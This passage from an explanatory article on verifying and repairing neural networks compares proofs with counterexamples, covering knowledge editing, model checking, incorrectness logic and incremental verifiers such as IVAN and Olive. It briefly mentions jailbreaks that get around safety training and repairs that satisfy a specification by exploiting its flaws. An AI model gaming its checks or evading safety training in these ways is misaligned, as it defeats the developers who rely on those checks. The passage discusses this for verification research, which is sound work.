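Suppose a positive f means that the skill is present. Testing x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 gives −0.5 every time, but f is positive between 0.525 and 0.575 and reaches 0.5 at x = 0.55. A narrower spike could fall between the points of a finer grid. A gradient attack that starts outside the spike also fails, because the function is flat there.

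Such pockets also appeared in networks not built to contain them. Among 160 small trained networks with four or five inputs, three edits passed every test, but the solver still found an input on which the skill worked. These pockets took up less than 0.00015% of the input space. A million random tests would miss a pocket at that upper limit about 22% of the time.

### Finding and fixing without a verifier

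Developers of language models already find and fix faults in the same cycle, but without a verifier. In knowledge editing, the fault is usually a wrong fact. ROME, as Ishimoto and colleagues describe it, finds the feed-forward layer where the model seems to store the fact and makes a small weight change to insert a new one. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts, and MEND trains a separate network to turn a gradient into a weight change. SERAC leaves the model unchanged, stores the corrections in a memory, and uses a classifier to determine when to apply them. It resembles a patch network, but without a proof of where the patch applies.

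Adversarial training follows the same cycle with an attack in place of the verifier. Hsu and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline did roughly this and still failed on 43% to 50% of new adversarial sentences in the sentiment task.

A developer who only needs to fix a list of prompts loses little by not having a verifier, because anyone can rerun the list. A verifier matters more when the repair must hold for every prompt of some kind. A failed attack doesn't prove that the fault is gone, so without a verifier the developer can't tell when to stop. Uddin and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, succeed on inputs that training and testing did not cover.

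### Could exact methods catch up?

Provable repair on lists may extend to larger models. The compute that PRoViT, PREPARED and ProGrad need depends mostly on the layers they edit, so a bigger model is not much harder to repair if only its last layers change. Verifiers have also improved greatly since Reluplex, and switching from exact solving to bounds let Uddin and colleagues handle about nine times as many noisy input values.

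Proving a repair over a region of inputs is harder than proving it for a list of prompts, because bounds usually get looser with every layer. Exact solving timed out when the transformer's width rose from 8 to 12. The number of possible prompts also grows exponentially with their length, and with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Uddin and colleagues avoid listing them by letting each token be a blend of several, but the bounds were already too loose at eight tokens. Proofs about all prompts to a current language model therefore look a long way off, but proved edits for lists of prompts are probably feasible now.

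### The missing specification

The main obstacle, which faster verifiers would not remove, is that a proof needs a definite set of allowed outputs. Every repair described above has one, such as a correct label or a limit on attributions. Nobody has written an agreed set for "does not help someone plan an attack", because whether a paragraph is dangerous can depend on the conversation. Tao and Thakur say that PREPARED's requirement for a formal property may be hard to meet for chatbot safety. Uddin and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which they call a proof of concept.

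One way around this is to use a stand-in, such as requiring the model to begin its reply with a refusal whenever a prompt is on a list. A proof of this would be exact but narrow, since a model can refuse in its first sentence and help in its second. Another way is to train a classifier to recognise harmful text and use its verdict as the specification. The classifier's mistakes would then be part of the specification, and a repair might satisfy it by exploiting those mistakes, much as some of the fairness repairs seem to have satisfied their specification by giving every applicant the same answer.

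Some requirements can be stated without defining harm. Uddin and colleagues run two copies of a network on inputs that differ only in a forbidden feature and prove a limit on how far the outputs can differ. On the gated transformer the limit was exactly zero. On a toy model whose skills shared units, an edit that provably removed the skill reduced the limit only from 63 to 10, so the feature still influenced the output. This kind of requirement could express a rule that untrusted text must not affect a particular decision, because a developer only has to state which input should not matter. It would not help with a model that gives dangerous advice to someone who asks for it directly, because the answer has to depend on the request.

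## Is a counterexample worth more than a proof?

Engineers faced this question long before anyone verified a neural network. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Joseph Sifakis, introduced model checking, which tests whether a design such as a circuit or a communication protocol obeys a rule. A model checker searches the states the design can reach, and if the rule fails, it returns a trace, a list of the steps from the start to the violation.

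In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) looked back on how the method spread. Clarke calls counterexample traces invaluable for debugging and reports that some people use model checking only to get them. EMC, an early tool, could detect that a rule failed but didn't produce a trace. Michael Browne added traces to a later tool in 1984. Emerson reasons that a method that finds bugs is enormously useful because most programs are wrong. He thinks older methods spread more slowly partly because they gave little help in finding bugs. They were also laborious, because people wrote the proofs by hand. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, the founders recalled 15-page papers that proved a half-page program correct.

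Bounded model checking concentrates on counterexamples even more. It looks only for traces up to a chosen length, encoding the search as one large logical formula for a solver. If the solver finds nothing, the engineer tries a longer trace or stops. Clarke describes a circuit with 9,510 memory cells and 9,499 inputs, whose formula had 4 million variables. The shortest bug took 37 steps, and the solver found it in 69 seconds. Turning a failed search into a proof requires a limit on how long the shortest trace could be, which is hard to compute for a large circuit. The whiRL researchers needed k-induction for the same reason. Clarke still thought in 2009 that bounded model checking was probably the most widely used form of model checking, even though it seldom produces a proof.

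The rest of the precedent favors counterexamples less clearly. In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes a 1981 paper in which he and Emerson argued that "proof construction is unnecessary" for systems with finitely many states, by which they meant proofs that people construct. A model checker that searches every state and finds no violation has proved that the system obeys the rule, and users relied on these proofs as well as on counterexamples.

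### Proving that a bug exists

In 2020, Peter O'Hearn published incorrectness logic, a theory of bug-finding. In the paper, which Bruni and Gori (2024) teach from in *Program analysis*, he observes that programmers may spend most of their time thinking about what goes wrong, even if they would like their programs to be correct. Ordinary program logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, is used to prove that every result of a program lies in a stated set, which may also include results that never occur. In incorrectness logic, every result in the stated set must occur, but the set may leave others out.

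For the toy network on the unit square, "Every output is at most 3.33" is a true statement of Hoare's kind, though the bound is loose because no output exceeds 3. "Every number from 2 to 3 is the output for some input" is a true statement of O'Hearn's kind, and it proves that the network breaks its limit of 2. A verifier's bounds give statements of Hoare's kind, which can prove safety but can also cause false alarms. A successful attack gives a statement of O'Hearn's kind about a single output.

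Bruni and Gori use Facebook to explain the practical motive. Programmers there made more than 100,000 code changes a week and would soon stop trusting a tool that raised false alarms, so the designers wanted one that reports only real errors, and within 15 minutes. *Finding real bugs in big programs with incorrectness logic* (2022) tested the idea with a tool called Pulse-X, which found 15 new bugs in the encryption library OpenSSL. The maintainers have since fixed them. The fixes are better evidence of usefulness than the number of bugs found, because they show that someone other than the researchers thought the reports worth acting on.

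### Does the argument carry over to neural networks?

A counterexample takes one run of the network to check, while a proof requires trust in the verifier unless a separate program can check it. ACT gave ten wrong answers in the 2026 competition, so that trust can be misplaced. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes verifiers that write out their proofs so that a separate, reliable program can check them. For the toy network with a limit of 3.1, the proof had two pieces, one with the second unit on and one with it off. A checker would confirm that the two cases cover the whole square and that the output stays below 3.1 in each. Checking thousands of pieces takes longer but requires no search. Even a checked proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program, whereas one run of that program can confirm a counterexample.

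Critics also point out, correctly, that a proof about a small region gives no information about inputs outside it. A counterexample covers even less, but unlike a proof that the network is already safe, it prompts a repair, and that repair can help with other inputs, as APRNN's did on foggy digits.

The argument that a counterexample shows what to fix is much weaker for networks than for circuits. An engineer can follow a circuit's trace to the first wrong step, although Clarke lists interpreting long traces among the field's unsolved problems. The toy network's counterexample, (0.9, 0.9), has no wrong step. Both hidden units are on and every weight contributes to the output of 2.6, so a developer could lower the output by changing any weight. The developer knows which input fails but still has to choose which weights to change.

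A counterexample's value therefore depends on the repair. Unless the "clear of conflict" rule was very important, a developer would have been better off keeping the faulty original network than accepting the SpecRepair network with 14.5% agreement.

Counterexamples also test the specification, an advantage that the model-checking comparison doesn't bring out. Sifakis points out that nobody agrees on how to tell whether a set of requirements is complete. If a specification is too strict, the verifier returns counterexamples and people find the mistake by examining them, as Katz and colleagues did with their 35 violations. If it is too weak, the verifier returns a proof and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. The credit networks that seem to give every applicant the same answer passed their fairness check this way.

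### What only a proof can do

Edsger Dijkstra, whom O'Hearn quotes, wrote in 1976 that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Boetius and colleagues argue that systems whose failure can threaten lives need mathematical guarantees.

A failed search for a counterexample is some evidence that a specification holds. Suppose a network violates half of the specifications a developer checks, and the falsifier finds 85% of the violations, which was SuperSimple's share of the winner's total in the competition. When the falsifier finds nothing, the chance of a violation falls from 50% to 13%. That may be enough for a photo-sorting app, but among a hundred specifications for which the falsifier found nothing, the network would still violate about 13.

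After a repair, a failed search is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. A loop that retrains until the falsifier finds nothing can only end with a failed search, whether or not faults remain, so the same falsifier can't independently check the result. A different falsifier would be a better check, and a verifier better still, as the extra counterexamples in the experiments by Boetius and colleagues showed.

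Their definitions also show that a developer can only partly choose between a proof and a counterexample. Verifiers and falsifiers both search for counterexamples, but a verifier always finds one if one exists. A proof is therefore the result of a complete search that found none. The developer chooses which tool to run and for how long, but the network determines which output they get.

In a repair loop, every round but the last ends in a counterexample, so a successful repair needs only one proof for each specification. This helps explain why using the verifier only at the end was often the fastest approach. A developer can also stop without a proof, as when adversarial training reaches its set amount of training or a loop's final verification times out, but then there is no guarantee that the network meets its specifications.

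Provable repair seems to support the case for proofs more strongly, because it guarantees that the repaired network meets its specification. PREPARED needs only a specification, not a counterexample. But Tao and Thakur tested it on networks that were known to violate their specifications. Without a counterexample, a developer could lose accuracy by repairing a network that already met its specification.

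### Proving again after every change

A proof covers only one set of weights, so a developer who repairs a second fault or rounds the weights to save memory has to prove the specification again. Counterexamples remain more useful after such changes because the developer can store them and rerun them after each update with very little computation, although passing these tests doesn't show that the fault is gone.

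Some proofs survive small changes. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) derive a bound on how much the last layer can change while a proof still holds. In the toy network with a limit of 3.1, the proof shows that the output never exceeds 3, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The values entering the output layer are largest at (1, 1), where they are 2 and 1. The vector (2, 1) has length √5, or about 2.24. Changing the two output weights by d1 and d2 can therefore raise the output by at most 2.24 times the length of (d1, d2). The old proof still works for any change of length up to 0.1/2.24, or about 0.045.

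The smallest repairs tend to leave no margin. For example, after the counterexample loop lowered w1 to 0.5, raising w2 by 1% gives 2.02 at (1, 0), which violates the specification again.

For larger changes, Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that reuses parts of the old proof:

1. While verifying the original network, it records the tree of splits that led to the proof.
2. It removes splits that barely improved the bounds.
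3. It starts verifying the new network from the pieces that remain, and calculates all the bounds again with the new weights.
4. If a piece still fails, it splits further, preferring units whose splits worked well before.

The new proof doesn't use the old bounds, so an unsuitable tree slows it down but cannot cause a wrong answer. In the IVAN paper's small worked example, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations and IVAN takes three. On one question about a digit classifier, IVAN cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Both networks must have the same units, so IVAN suits weight edits such as APRNN's better than patches, which add ReLUs.

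Most rounds of a repair loop end in a counterexample. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool designed to find counterexamples sooner. Olive also starts from the old tree, but it first checks the pieces where a counterexample seems most likely, based on how badly the bound fails and how deep the piece lies in the tree. Depth matters because estimates are tighter on deeper pieces, so a failure there is less likely to be a false alarm. In tests on 1,445 questions about classifiers with rounded or deleted weights, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN where a counterexample existed and about equally fast where the specification held.

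In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse a different part of the search, its conflicts. A conflict is a combination of units on and off that the verifier has proved cannot produce a violation. In the toy network, the output is at most 1.5 when the second unit is off, so it cannot exceed 2. The verifier can skip that case whenever it later searches a smaller part of the square. Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts in a separate logic solver, which can also combine several of them to deduce that another unit must be on or off.

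Reusing a learned conflict is safe only if the network stays the same and the new query is narrower than the old one. If further training raised w1 to 1.5, the output at (0.5, 1) would be 2.25 with the second unit off, and a verifier that still skipped that case could miss the counterexample. Learned conflicts therefore reduce the computation each proof needs, but don't carry over to the repaired network.

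| What changed between runs | Networks | Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | image classifiers | IVAN | 2.4 on average |
| weights rounded to 16 bits | ACAS Xu | IVAN | 9.5 |
| weights rounded to 8 bits | ACAS Xu | IVAN | 3.1 |
| every weight changed at random by 2% | five image classifiers | IVAN | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| every weight changed at random by 10% | five image classifiers | IVAN | 0.6 to 1.05 |
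| smaller allowed change to the image | digit classifier | learned conflicts | 1.35 |
| input set cut into pieces | spacecraft docking certificate | learned conflicts | 1.92 |

A speed-up below 1 means that starting from scratch was faster, as it was for four of the five classifiers after 10% changes. None of these tests used a repair, although Ugare and colleagues built IVAN partly for that purpose. They argue that changing every weight by even 2% alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning usually does. If so, a light repair might allow as much speed-up as rounding did, but a repair that halves a weight, as in the toy network, may not.

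Gains of this size matter most when verification is already practical. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to measure how much each of 1,000 digit images could change before the network changed its label. The verifier finished 185 images within the time limit with learned conflicts and 160 without them, leaving more than 80% unfinished in both cases. Each extra unit that a verifier has to split can double its work, so in the worst case, doubling its speed lets it split only one more unit in the same time.

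### Which output did people act on?

Aviation and control engineers have published very little about this. The closest thing to a user's record is the source of the docking certificate in the table, a counterexample loop that trained a Lyapunov function for a spacecraft controller. The loop's designers added each counterexample to the training data, and their goal was the final proofs. Elsaleh and colleagues reran the loop and collected its 680 verification questions. Proving took a large part of the time. The 491 questions that needed splitting took about 11.5 hours in total without learned conflicts and 6 hours with them.

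In the robot study by Amir and colleagues, proofs were more useful than counterexamples for choosing a policy, because almost every policy had a counterexample and only two had proofs. For the aircraft networks, counterexamples were more useful because they led Katz and colleagues to reconsider a specification. None of these researchers was deciding whether to put a system into service, which is the decision for which a proof should matter most.
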